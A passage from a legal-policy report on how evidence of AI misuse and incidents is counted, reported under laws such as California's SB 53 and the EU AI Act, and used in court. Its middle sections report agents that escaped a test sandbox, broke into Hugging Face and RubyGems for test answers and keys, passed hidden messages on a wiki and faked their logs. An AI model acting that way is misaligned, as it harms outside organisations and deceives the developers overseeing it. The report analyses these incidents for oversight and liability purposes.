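Researchers without access to providers' records often use public databases, which collect incidents mainly from the news. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count from such a database depends on how readily people report incidents, how much people use AI, and how often that use causes harm. News-based databases also favor sudden, dramatic events reported in English over slow or widely spread harms.

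Entries in an incident database can cover very different numbers of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries each concerned one person, but the 2025 entries together represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances, because a few of them summarized large numbers of conversations. The increase was therefore sixfold when counted by entries and at least five-thousandfold when counted by instances.

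*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 public records of AI agents failing or coming under attack. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 24 percent involved realized harm. That percentage depends on how incidents entered the registry, so it should not be read as the chance that an agent's failure hurts someone.

In the full registry, 179 of the 202 records that began with a real attack or an accidental failure involved realized harm, compared with only 5 of the 285 that came from security researchers reporting or demonstrating a flaw. The overall percentage of records with realized harm therefore depends mostly on how many researchers' reports the registry contains. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises that percentage from 24 to 40. Kumar and colleagues accordingly advise against using the registry to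 estimate failure rates. A lawyer could still use it to find similar earlier events, which may help show that a company should have foreseen a failure.

### Checking what the monitoring missed

The most direct remedy is to review a random sample of unflagged accounts. Suppose a provider has 100 million such accounts, and trained reviewers find three cases of fraud in a random sample of 10,000. The best estimate is that 30,000 are fraudulent, but with only three cases, chance alone leaves a range of about 6,000 to 88,000. If the reviewers found none, the true number could still plausibly be as high as 30,000.

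Estimating rare misuse requires large samples and very accurate reviewers. On a service with about 100 million accounts, if reviewers wrongly label one innocent account in 10,000 as fraudulent, they add about 10,000 false cases to the estimate. A provider can improve the estimate by sampling more heavily from accounts with middling classifier scores and then adjusting for this in the calculation. It cannot sample conversations that it does not store, such as those under zero data retention.

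An audit like this could largely settle the question about the 832 accounts. If Anthropic had audited random samples from both halves of the year and scored them the same way, it could have compared the higher-risk share among all misusers instead of only among those it caught. In most cases the reviewers would still see only requests and answers, so the audit would measure misuse rather than injury.

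A count also needs a denominator, the number of cases in which the event could have happened. Amazon found its 4,376 confirmed images while scanning what it describes as billions of items, so the confirmed rate was below five in a million. The number of images is serious regardless, but the rate is a better measure of how common such material is on the public web. If a provider's bans for fraud double while its number of users triples, bans per user fall by a third.

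Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating the trend in harm and the trend in use separately, then comparing them. This works even if a database misses most incidents, as long as it misses about the same share each year. That condition fails when detection is improving, as it was at Anthropic. Their method also allows the conclusion that the data are too poor to classify a trend, which is sometimes correct.

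Insurers may eventually have better denominators than anyone else, because they know how many policies they have sold and customers who suffer a covered loss have a reason to report it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) recommends that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents from public sources and their policyholders' private data. The database would begin with losses, which providers' records rarely contain, but it would miss uninsured victims.

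### Estimating hidden cases from two lists

Capture-recapture is a way to estimate the size of a population that nobody can count in full. Biologists studying fish catch some, mark them and put them back, then count the marked fish in a second catch. Two providers could try this with their lists of malicious actors.

Suppose one provider has identified 200 malicious actors and another has identified 150, with 30 on both lists. The first provider has therefore found 20 percent of the second provider's actors. If the second list is a fair sample of all malicious actors, the first provider's 200 are about 20 percent of them, so the total is about 1,000. The general formula is the product of the two list sizes divided by the overlap (200 × 150 ÷ 30). The two lists contain 320 different actors, so about 680 would remain undiscovered.

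The method assumes that appearing on one list does not affect an actor's chance of appearing on the other. AI companies break this assumption whenever they warn each other about an attacker, as Anthropic did in the dating-app case. If shared intelligence raises the overlap to 60 names, the formula gives 200 × 150 ÷ 60 = 500, half the previous estimate. The estimated number of undiscovered actors falls from 680 to 210, even though the actual number of actors misusing the systems has not changed.

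The estimate can just as easily be too high. Attackers may stay with one provider, or they may use different names at each, so the companies fail to recognize them as the same person. If this cut the overlap to 15, the estimate would double to 2,000.

Providers could reduce the error by recording how they found each actor and leaving out those they learned about from each other. A third list, perhaps from a security firm that investigates break-ins, would help statisticians estimate how far the lists depend on one another. But no adjustment can account for people who had no chance of appearing on any list, such as someone who uses only an open-weight model and whose victims never call an investigator. Kumar and colleagues merged 115 duplicate records in their own registry but did not use them to estimate how many events had gone unreported, because their sources overlapped and were not random.

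Under Rule 702, an expert who presented the estimate of 1,000 in a US federal court would have to defend its assumptions. The other side's lawyer would first ask how often the two companies exchange names. A random audit would be much easier to defend because the provider controls how it draws the sample.

### Formaldehyde and the complaint homes

Courts have dealt with selected data about other products. The closest precedent for a regulator is the Fifth Circuit's *Gulf South Insulation v. United States Consumer Product Safety Commission* (1983). The case concerned a foam insulation that gives off formaldehyde gas. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had banned it from homes and schools in 1982 because of the risks of irritation and cancer.

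The CPSC had formaldehyde measurements from 1,164 insulated homes, including 827 whose occupants had complained. It combined these measurements with the results of an experiment on rats in a computer model, which predicted up to 51 additional cancers for every million people who lived with the foam for nine years. The court vacated the ban. It accepted that the foam raised formaldehyde levels, but objected that the model was supposed to describe an average home and the CPSC had never tested a random sample. It also objected to basing a precise estimate on one experiment with 240 rats.

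A Canadian study in the court's footnotes suggests how much the choice of homes can affect the results. Insulated homes that had been the subject of inquiries averaged 0.054 parts per million of formaldehyde, randomly selected insulated homes averaged 0.040, and homes without the foam averaged 0.034. Using the inquiry homes instead of the random ones more than tripled the foam's apparent effect, from 0.006 parts per million to 0.020. The CPSC fairly objected that the study did not account for the age of the foam, since new foam gives off more gas.

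The court agreed with the CPSC that the complaints together "do identify a real problem." But they could not show how likely an injury was, and the law required the agency to weigh that likelihood against the burden of a ban. The CPSC thought the ruling contained serious errors and asked for a rehearing. CPSC's *Ban On UFFI Lifted* records that the government's top appellate lawyer then decided not to take the case to the Supreme Court, but stressed that he did not disagree with the merits of the ban.

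The 832 accounts resemble the complaint homes, since Anthropic selected them because they showed signs of misuse. An agency that used them to forecast national losses from AI-assisted hacking would invite the same challenge. They would be stronger evidence that hackers use these models inside victims' networks. The *Gulf South* court applied a product safety statute that it read as requiring a "harder look" at the evidence, so an agency acting under a different statute might meet a more lenient court.

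### Reports of side effects

Reports that a person fell ill after taking a drug have the same weakness as incident reports about AI. They come from whoever decides to report, and some of the illnesses would have happened anyway. In the Eleventh Circuit's *McClain v. Metabolife International, Inc* (2005), four people sued the maker of a weight-loss supplement containing caffeine and ephedrine, a stimulant from the ephedra plant. Three had suffered strokes and one a heart attack. A jury awarded them $4.1 million (Halliday, 2005, *Metabolife International wins appeal over ephedra*).

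The appeals court reversed the verdict because the trial judge should not have admitted the plaintiffs' experts. One of them had relied partly on studies of side-effect reports sent to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The researchers themselves had written that the reports did not prove cause. The expert also did not know the background risk, meaning how often people have strokes and heart attacks without taking the supplement. Both are so common that some users would suffer them by coincidence.

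The Eleventh Circuit held in *Rider v. Sandoz Pharm. Corp.* (2002) that case reports alone cannot prove that a drug caused an injury, though a plaintiff can win without a large population study. Someone suing an AI provider over a phishing loss could face a similar objection if they relied on other victims' stories. People lost money to phishing long before chatbots, and the stories do not show how many more people lose money to it now.

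The FDA had more success using similar evidence to regulate. Its first attempt to restrict ephedrine supplements went badly because the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA relied too heavily on side-effect reports. The Tan Sheet's *AERs Can Prove Causality* (2003) reports that the FDA, commenting on a later report from the same office, called it "technically true" that side-effect reports cannot establish cause on their own, but argued that this statement did not adequately reflect current scientific standards for assessing them. The FDA banned ephedra supplements in 2004. New Hope (2008) quotes a commentator who noted that the evidence in *McClain* overlapped with the FDA's evidence for the ban, and that the court had distinguished proof of cause in a lawsuit from a decision about public health.

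That distinction is reasonable. The FDA had to judge whether a product was too risky to sell, while the jury had to decide what had caused four particular illnesses. A regulator considering a risky AI feature could give some weight to a cluster of incident reports even if none of the victims could win a lawsuit with them. *Gulf South* suggests that the regulator should also collect a random sample if it wants to quantify the risk.

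Reports can matter most when the issue is what a company kept from its investors. Matrixx sold a cold remedy, and its shareholders sued because it had not disclosed reports that some users lost their sense of smell. Matrixx argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and so could not be important to investors. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument in March 2011 (SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011)). Pillsbury's *High Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Materiality Test* explains that courts must instead consider the "total mix" of information available to investors, including the source, content and context of the reports.

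A publicly traded AI company could face the same kind of claim if it assured shareholders that its safeguards worked without disclosing a cluster of serious misuse cases. The shareholders would have to show that the cases would have mattered to a reasonable investor and that the company misled investors knowingly or recklessly. They would not need to know what share of all misuse the cases represented, or prove that the model had caused each injury. The company's internal counts would be good evidence of what it knew, even if they were a biased measure of misuse.

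## Incident reports that the law requires

Threat reports and ban totals contain only what a provider chooses to publish. Incident reporting laws limit that choice somewhat by requiring companies to tell an authority about certain events, often within days. These reports should be less selective, and they can help show what a company knew and when. But few of the misuse cases described so far would have to be reported, because most of these laws require a report only after serious harm.

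### Who must report, to whom and how fast

No US federal law clearly requires an AI company to report that one of its models broke into someone else's computers, as Fischer and Presta note in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026). Three states have laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train the largest models, to report a "critical safety incident." California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the beginning of 2027.

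The EU's AI Act imposes two duties to report a "serious incident." Article 55 applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If a serious incident involves a hiring tool that runs on an OpenAI model, OpenAI and the tool's provider might each have to report it, to different authorities.

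| Law | Applies from | Reports go to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | Start of 2027 | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | State authorities | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
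| EU AI Act, Article 73 | August 2026 under the original Act | National market surveillance authorities | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for the widest or most disruptive incidents |

California sets a shorter deadline for emergencies. A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Article 55 sets no deadline in days, but the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI does. Companies that sign it have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. OpenAI has signed the whole code, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

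Article 73 may have little effect for some time. The European Commission had expected it to apply from August 2026, but the digital omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones the main rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 or later. The Commission's draft guidance on reporting expressly excludes Article 55 (European Commission, 2025), so it does not help with chatbots or agents either.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

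California's law lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a person dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. The law sets the level of catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.
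3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three require harm that has already happened. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition.

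California's legislators chose this narrow scope. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, amendments limited some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm" and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's bill was broader at the time and, according to the San Francisco Public Press, would have covered hacking incidents with only a potential for serious harm. New York later aligned its definition with California's.

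These laws would not require a provider to report a phishing campaign that emptied 10,000 bank accounts if nobody was physically hurt and the losses stayed below a billion dollars. They probably wouldn't require a report of an espionage operation like GTG-1002 either. Mandatory reports are therefore a poor source of evidence of ordinary misuse, even when it is very harmful.

### The Hugging Face break-in under each definition

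The best test of these definitions so far is an incident that involved no malicious user. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, could hack. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Agents built on the models escaped through an unknown software flaw, then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for open-weight models and datasets, to get the test answers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and OpenAI revealed five days later that its models were responsible.

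OpenAI later gave the research nonprofit METR limited access to investigate. METR found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board where they left one another secret messages, and that 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Agents also faked parts of their own activity logs. Hugging Face was not the only target. OpenAI confirmed that its models had broken into accounts on four publicly available services, and the technology company Modal Labs told reporters that an agent had accessed its systems, according to Fortune (2026).

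Nobody was physically injured and the monetary harm was limited, which rules out the three categories that depend on harm. The fourth has three conditions, and all of them must be met:

- **Deception of the developer.** Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought this was unclear because public reports did not say whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's later finding about the faked logs makes it easier to argue that they had.
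- **Outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** This is arguably met, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set tasks in a controlled environment. It did not plan for an attack on a real company.
- **A materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest condition to satisfy, because a break-in with little damage is a long way from 50 deaths. A lawyer who thought OpenAI should have reported could answer that SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks by models without meaningful human oversight. On that reading, the agents showed the right kind of behavior on a small scale.

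California decided that no report was due. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold." METR published its findings about two weeks later, so the evidence of deception may have looked weaker at the time of the hearing. The state's attorney general has since announced an investigation. The New York and Illinois laws probably would not have required a report either if they had been in force.

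The EU's definition of a serious incident also depends on harm, but it covers more kinds. The incident must directly or indirectly lead to one of four results: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment (DLA Piper, 2025). The break-in did not kill anyone or seriously harm anyone's health, and nobody has reported irreversible disruption. Exposure of personal data might count as an infringement of fundamental rights obligations, but Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported rogue attacks exposed none. That leaves harm to property, and the Act does not define when an intrusion into a computer system is serious enough to qualify.

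Lawyers disagree about whether the attack was reportable. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that it was reportable, though similar incidents in future may not be. The Commission's guidelines support this conclusion by counting cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines are not binding.

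OpenAI could also have argued that the Act did not apply at all. Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and that the duty in Article 55 is tied to market access. OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible was never released. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear whether a model's escape turns a laboratory test into a real-world one.

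OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the office found OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the recipients of such requests, but she listed the subjects as security, external evaluation and "monitoring how models are used" (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The last subject could include misuse monitoring data. The requests may produce better evidence than OpenAI's notification did, because the AI Office can ask for the records behind the notification.

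### RubyGems and the German wiki

OpenAI treated an earlier incident differently. On May 12, 2026, the maintainers of RubyGems, a public registry of software packages for the programming language Ruby, stopped accepting new accounts because of what looked like a major attack. The freeze lasted four days, and they removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026).

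The connection with OpenAI became public only in September, when three outside researchers traced the packages to its agents. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Willison, 2026) summarizes their evidence. Many packages had "oai" in their names or author details, and the code looked as if a language model had written it. OpenAI had also already admitted that the agents in another incident were its own, and these packages fetched the same sort of files using similar tricks. Willison finds this similarity the most convincing evidence. Security firms attribute attacks to known groups in a similar way, and the comparison required no access to OpenAI's logs.

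OpenAI then confirmed that its agents had used RubyGems, but said it was for harmless tasks and to collect public information. It could not confirm the claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. The researchers had found attempts to steal API keys, though it is not clear whether any succeeded.

A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the RubyGems incident and was in contact with OpenAI but had received no formal incident report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* presents this as a failure to comply with the Act, while acknowledging that the Act is unclear about how serious an incident must be. It also suggests that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly, since it reported the Hugging Face incident, its most serious known one. Yet a four-day freeze and a large clean-up are real harm to an identifiable organization, and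 a court could measure that harm fairly easily. If such harm falls below the threshold, the EU's files will omit some actual harm as well as near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

Willison points out that OpenAI either failed to find the attack in its own logs, even after the other incidents had come to light, or knew about it and did not tell RubyGems. A reporting duty would help little in the first case, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed.

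A third incident shows how hard it is for outsiders to check compliance. OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and posted about 18,000 messages there, mostly to communicate with one another. Outside researchers discovered this too. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that a Commission spokesperson had confirmed receiving an incident report about the wiki but would not give its date. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the case. The public cannot resolve the contradiction because the Commission does not publish the reports. Without the date, outsiders also cannot judge whether a report came "without undue delay".

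### Ten incidents put through a set of criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, looked for a more general explanation of what reporting rules miss. They drew up eight criteria based on AI laws and on practice in fields such as public health and finance. The criteria include whether AI was a cause, whether several incidents share a root cause, how severe the harm was, and whether the event was a near miss. They used these criteria to classify each of ten incidents as "escalate" if it needed international coordination, "alert" if other countries should hear about it or might need support, or "discard" otherwise.

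Five incidents reached "escalate," including GTG-1002 and a cluster of Russian influence campaigns. Two reached "alert." In one of these, a database at a platform for AI agents had exposed 1.5 million access tokens. Gomez and colleagues discarded the other three. The first was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. The second involved a military targeting system, which fell outside the scope of the rules. The third was a school shooting by a ChatGPT user whose violent conversations OpenAI's systems had reportedly flagged. They discarded it because the AI was a possible means of detecting the danger, not part of its cause.

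The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI had a clear role. The team then compared the criteria with SB 53 and the EU's AI Act and found four features of those laws that would hide other kinds of harm.

The first problem is that a report is required only once harm is confirmed. If a model helps someone with a biological weapon, the provider can see the answer but not what the person does with it, while the authorities who might see the result don't know about the conversation. Public health rules deal with a similar problem by requiring even a single case of smallpox to be reported immediately.

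The laws also assess incidents one at a time. xAI's Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual sexualized images an hour at the peak, and each might look minor on its own. By contrast, the EU's rules on technology failures at financial firms require companies to add up incidents with the same root cause.

Thresholds cause a third problem. The EU's are vague. "Serious harm" to health has no measurable definition, so a developer may not be able to test for it. California's are precise but so high that a breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 users would fall well below them. The EU's financial rules are in between, with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients or €100,000 in losses.

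Finally, both laws are written for events with a beginning and an end. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 500,000 people, show signs associated with psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Such harms can't be tied to a particular day. Gomez and colleagues suggest monitoring their rate and requiring a report when it rises abnormally, much as banks do with fraud losses.

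The study gives good reasons to expect under-detection but does not measure how much occurs. The team selected ten incidents to cover known areas of risk, so the results can't be used to estimate a rate, and other assessors might have judged the incidents differently. On the study's numerical scale, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the required severity in any single category. Both escalated only after the team considered the incidents together, so the outcome depends heavily on how assessors group them. Under the proposal to monitor rates, a better classifier could set off the alarm even if nothing else had changed, a weakness also seen in the study of 832 banned accounts.

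### What a report is worth as evidence

A mandatory report can be good evidence that an event happened and that the company knew about it by a certain date, but it may prove little else. Arnold and Llerena write that the existing laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. SB 53 also requires the developer to state why the event qualifies as a reportable incident and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

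Arnold and Llerena list questions about the Hugging Face incident that a legally required report need not answer. They ask how secure the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had received, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar incidents before. A plaintiff suing for negligence would want the same information.

The Commission published a reporting template for Article 55 in November 2025 and made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. This gives a company only limited protection in a US lawsuit, since Rule 801(d)(2) lets a plaintiff use the company's own statements against it even if they admit no fault. If a report confirmed that the company's agents entered a named firm's systems on a certain date, that firm could use the statement as evidence.

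Getting hold of the report is the harder problem. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, so a victim may not learn that one exists. But the exemption alone does not stop a plaintiff from demanding the company's copy once a lawsuit has survived a motion to dismiss.

A report on a high-risk system under Article 73 could provide more evidence about cause. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the time limit for reporting starts when the provider has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Filing therefore indicates that the provider considers such a link at least reasonably likely. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. However, the first report may be incomplete, and a cautious provider might file before it has reached a firm view.

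Nobody outside the company has to investigate incidents involving frontier models. Even the EU requires no independent investigation, according to GovAI's September 2026 policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. METR's inquiry into Hugging Face was voluntary and covered only 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity as early as May. METR also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded, the questions that matter most for proving fault.

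Neither California nor the AI Office appears to have published how many reports it has received. SB 53 requires California's emergency office to produce anonymized annual summaries from January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. A total of zero could mean that companies were ignoring the law, or that they had obeyed it and nothing had reached the threshold. In either case, the total would not include the Hugging Face attack.

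### Where to set the threshold

Arnold and Llerena argue for a lower threshold mainly because current laws require a developer to decide whether an incident shows increased catastrophic risk before anyone has the information to judge that. Reports are meant to produce that information. If authorities hear only about mass casualties, they will learn little beyond what is already in the news. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security, even if nobody was hurt.

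GovAI's brief similarly recommends that incident reports cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Three of its other proposals would directly improve the evidence by requiring developers to preserve specified data, making it easier to tell which company's agent was responsible, and providing for independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases. Preserved data might have shown whether OpenAI could have found the RubyGems attack in its own logs, and easier identification might have spared outside researchers the work of tracing it.

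One reason for a high reporting threshold is that large numbers of trivial reports could bury the important ones, especially at a small agency. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Reporting also takes up the time of engineers who may still be trying to stop the incident. A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that the state's law was never meant to capture all of AI companies' cybersecurity incidents.

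A broad reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for problems. If a developer has to report whatever its risk assessment uncovers, and no law says how thorough the assessment must be, a superficial assessment is the cheapest option. To address this, Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum standards for assessments, periodic reports on less urgent events, and permission to combine and anonymize cases. In an emergency, the company could send a short notice first and the details later. These measures would answer much of the objection about cost, but anonymized totals would do little to help a victim prove a particular injury.

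California's law is under pressure to change. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the Hugging Face attack would have been covered by his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, but since the attack they have publicly called for a stronger SB 53. Newsom's spokesperson said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats." But the annual review written into the law in 2025 covers the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer but not of a critical safety incident, so changing that last definition would take a new law.

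GovAI would also test safe harbors, which give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports. A safe harbor against regulatory fines might encourage companies to reveal more without disadvantaging victims. If it also barred plaintiffs from using the reports in court, regulators would still learn more about AI incidents, but the people harmed would lose some of their best evidence.

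## Showing that the AI made a difference to the harm

OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, so nobody could argue that the break-in would have happened without AI. The AI's effect is harder to prove in misuse cases, because a person was already trying to cause the harm and may have had other tools. A provider's log alone is rarely enough to settle whether the AI made a difference, which is the fifth step of proof.

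### What courts ask about cause

US courts usually start with the but-for test, asking whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's negligence. They compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had been careful, not with a world without AI. If a provider carelessly let a phishing request through, the victim has to show that a reasonable safeguard would probably have prevented her loss. The provider can respond that the fraudster, if refused, would have written the email himself or used another company's chatbot.

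The but-for test can be met even if a model mainly adds speed, as providers often say theirs do. Suppose a fraudster would have emailed 50 people by hand, but a chatbot let him email 5,000. If he would have picked his 50 at random from those 5,000, there is a 99 percent chance that he reached any given victim only because of the chatbot. That is far above the "more likely than not" standard, even if the chatbot's emails were no more convincing than his own.

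The but-for test gives an odd answer when two causes would each have been enough. In the textbook example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, so each person who started a fire could argue that the house would have burned anyway. The same problem would arise if a hacker ran two companies' agents side by side and got into the same server with both. In such cases, courts ask whether each cause was a "substantial factor" in the harm. California uses the substantial factor test in most negligence cases. Its standard jury instructions require only more than a remote or trivial contribution, but as with the but-for test, conduct usually doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it.

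The provider can also argue that the criminal's free choice broke the causal chain between the provider's conduct and the injury. Older cases often accepted this argument. Modern US courts mostly ask whether the crime was foreseeable, and a crime generally does not break the chain if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a hotel that gives a stranger the key to a guest's room cannot avoid liability for a theft by arguing that the stranger chose to steal.

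AI agents may weaken the provider's argument further. A user who asks a model for a phishing draft still has to decide whether to send it. When an agent breaks into a network, the provider's system issues the commands after the user's instruction, so there may be no later human choice to blame. A court could still treat the agent as the criminal's tool and hold the user wholly responsible.

### Marginal risk as a test for policy

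Policymakers often ask about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines or older software. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a framework for assessing it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), during a debate over whether governments should restrict open-weight models. An analyst names a specific threat, then asks how large the risk already was, how well existing defenses handle it, how much risk the model adds and how easily people could defend against the added risk. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had left some of these questions unanswered. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, took a similar approach in its report on open weights. It concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions and recommended that the government keep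 monitoring the risks.

Showing marginal risk takes more evidence than proving a tort claim because marginal risk concerns the total effect on society. If hackers use a model in ten thefts and defenders use it to prevent fifteen, the marginal risk may well be negative, but the ten victims' claims are no weaker. Each victim has to prove the facts of one theft, while someone who wants to restrict the model needs figures for all thefts, with and without it. The case for restriction requires less in one respect, since it can rest on a forecast and needs no past victim.

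AI companies now use the test when they release models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial by Reflection, Beam's developer, in which novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Some could use only Beam and others only Kimi K3, an existing model. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Kimi K3 is a sensible baseline for deciding whether to release Beam, but the comparison would be little use to a court that wanted to know whether AI had helped at all, because both groups had a model.

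### Biology trials with novices

Randomized trials are the most direct way to estimate what people could have done without AI. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, so differences in skill should roughly even out between the groups.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the largest public trial in a biology laboratory, which took place in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other group could use only the internet.

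Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The AI group did better on most of the individual tasks. For example, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the team estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, but the plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI hindered them, to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

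The results on computer-based tasks were very different. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology questions and design problems, with up to 13 hours for some of them. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The models were again from around mid-2025. The design was weaker than in the laboratory trial, because ten participants alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed order. Models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give.

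*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, suggests from the two studies that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. A lawyer should therefore be careful about using a high score on a written plan to prove what someone could have made.

Earlier results were also mixed. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 biology exercise with 15 teams that showed no significant uplift, and a later trial in which Claude Opus 4 had an uplift ratio of 2.53.

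### Hacking trials and the age of the models

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the UK AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, a research organization, to find out how much AI helps less skilled hackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave 157 people a set of hacking challenges. Half could use 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and half had no AI. Most differences between the groups in how many people completed a whole attack were not statistically significant, and almost nobody completed the harder attacks. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for more technical participants.

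Safeguards also slowed some participants in the trial. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40 percent of the people refused had to follow up three or more times. This delay is relevant if a victim argues that stronger safeguards would have stopped an attack in time.

These results were out of date within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that required no real knowledge of hacking. This second study had no comparison group of people, and no defenders were trying to stop the agent.

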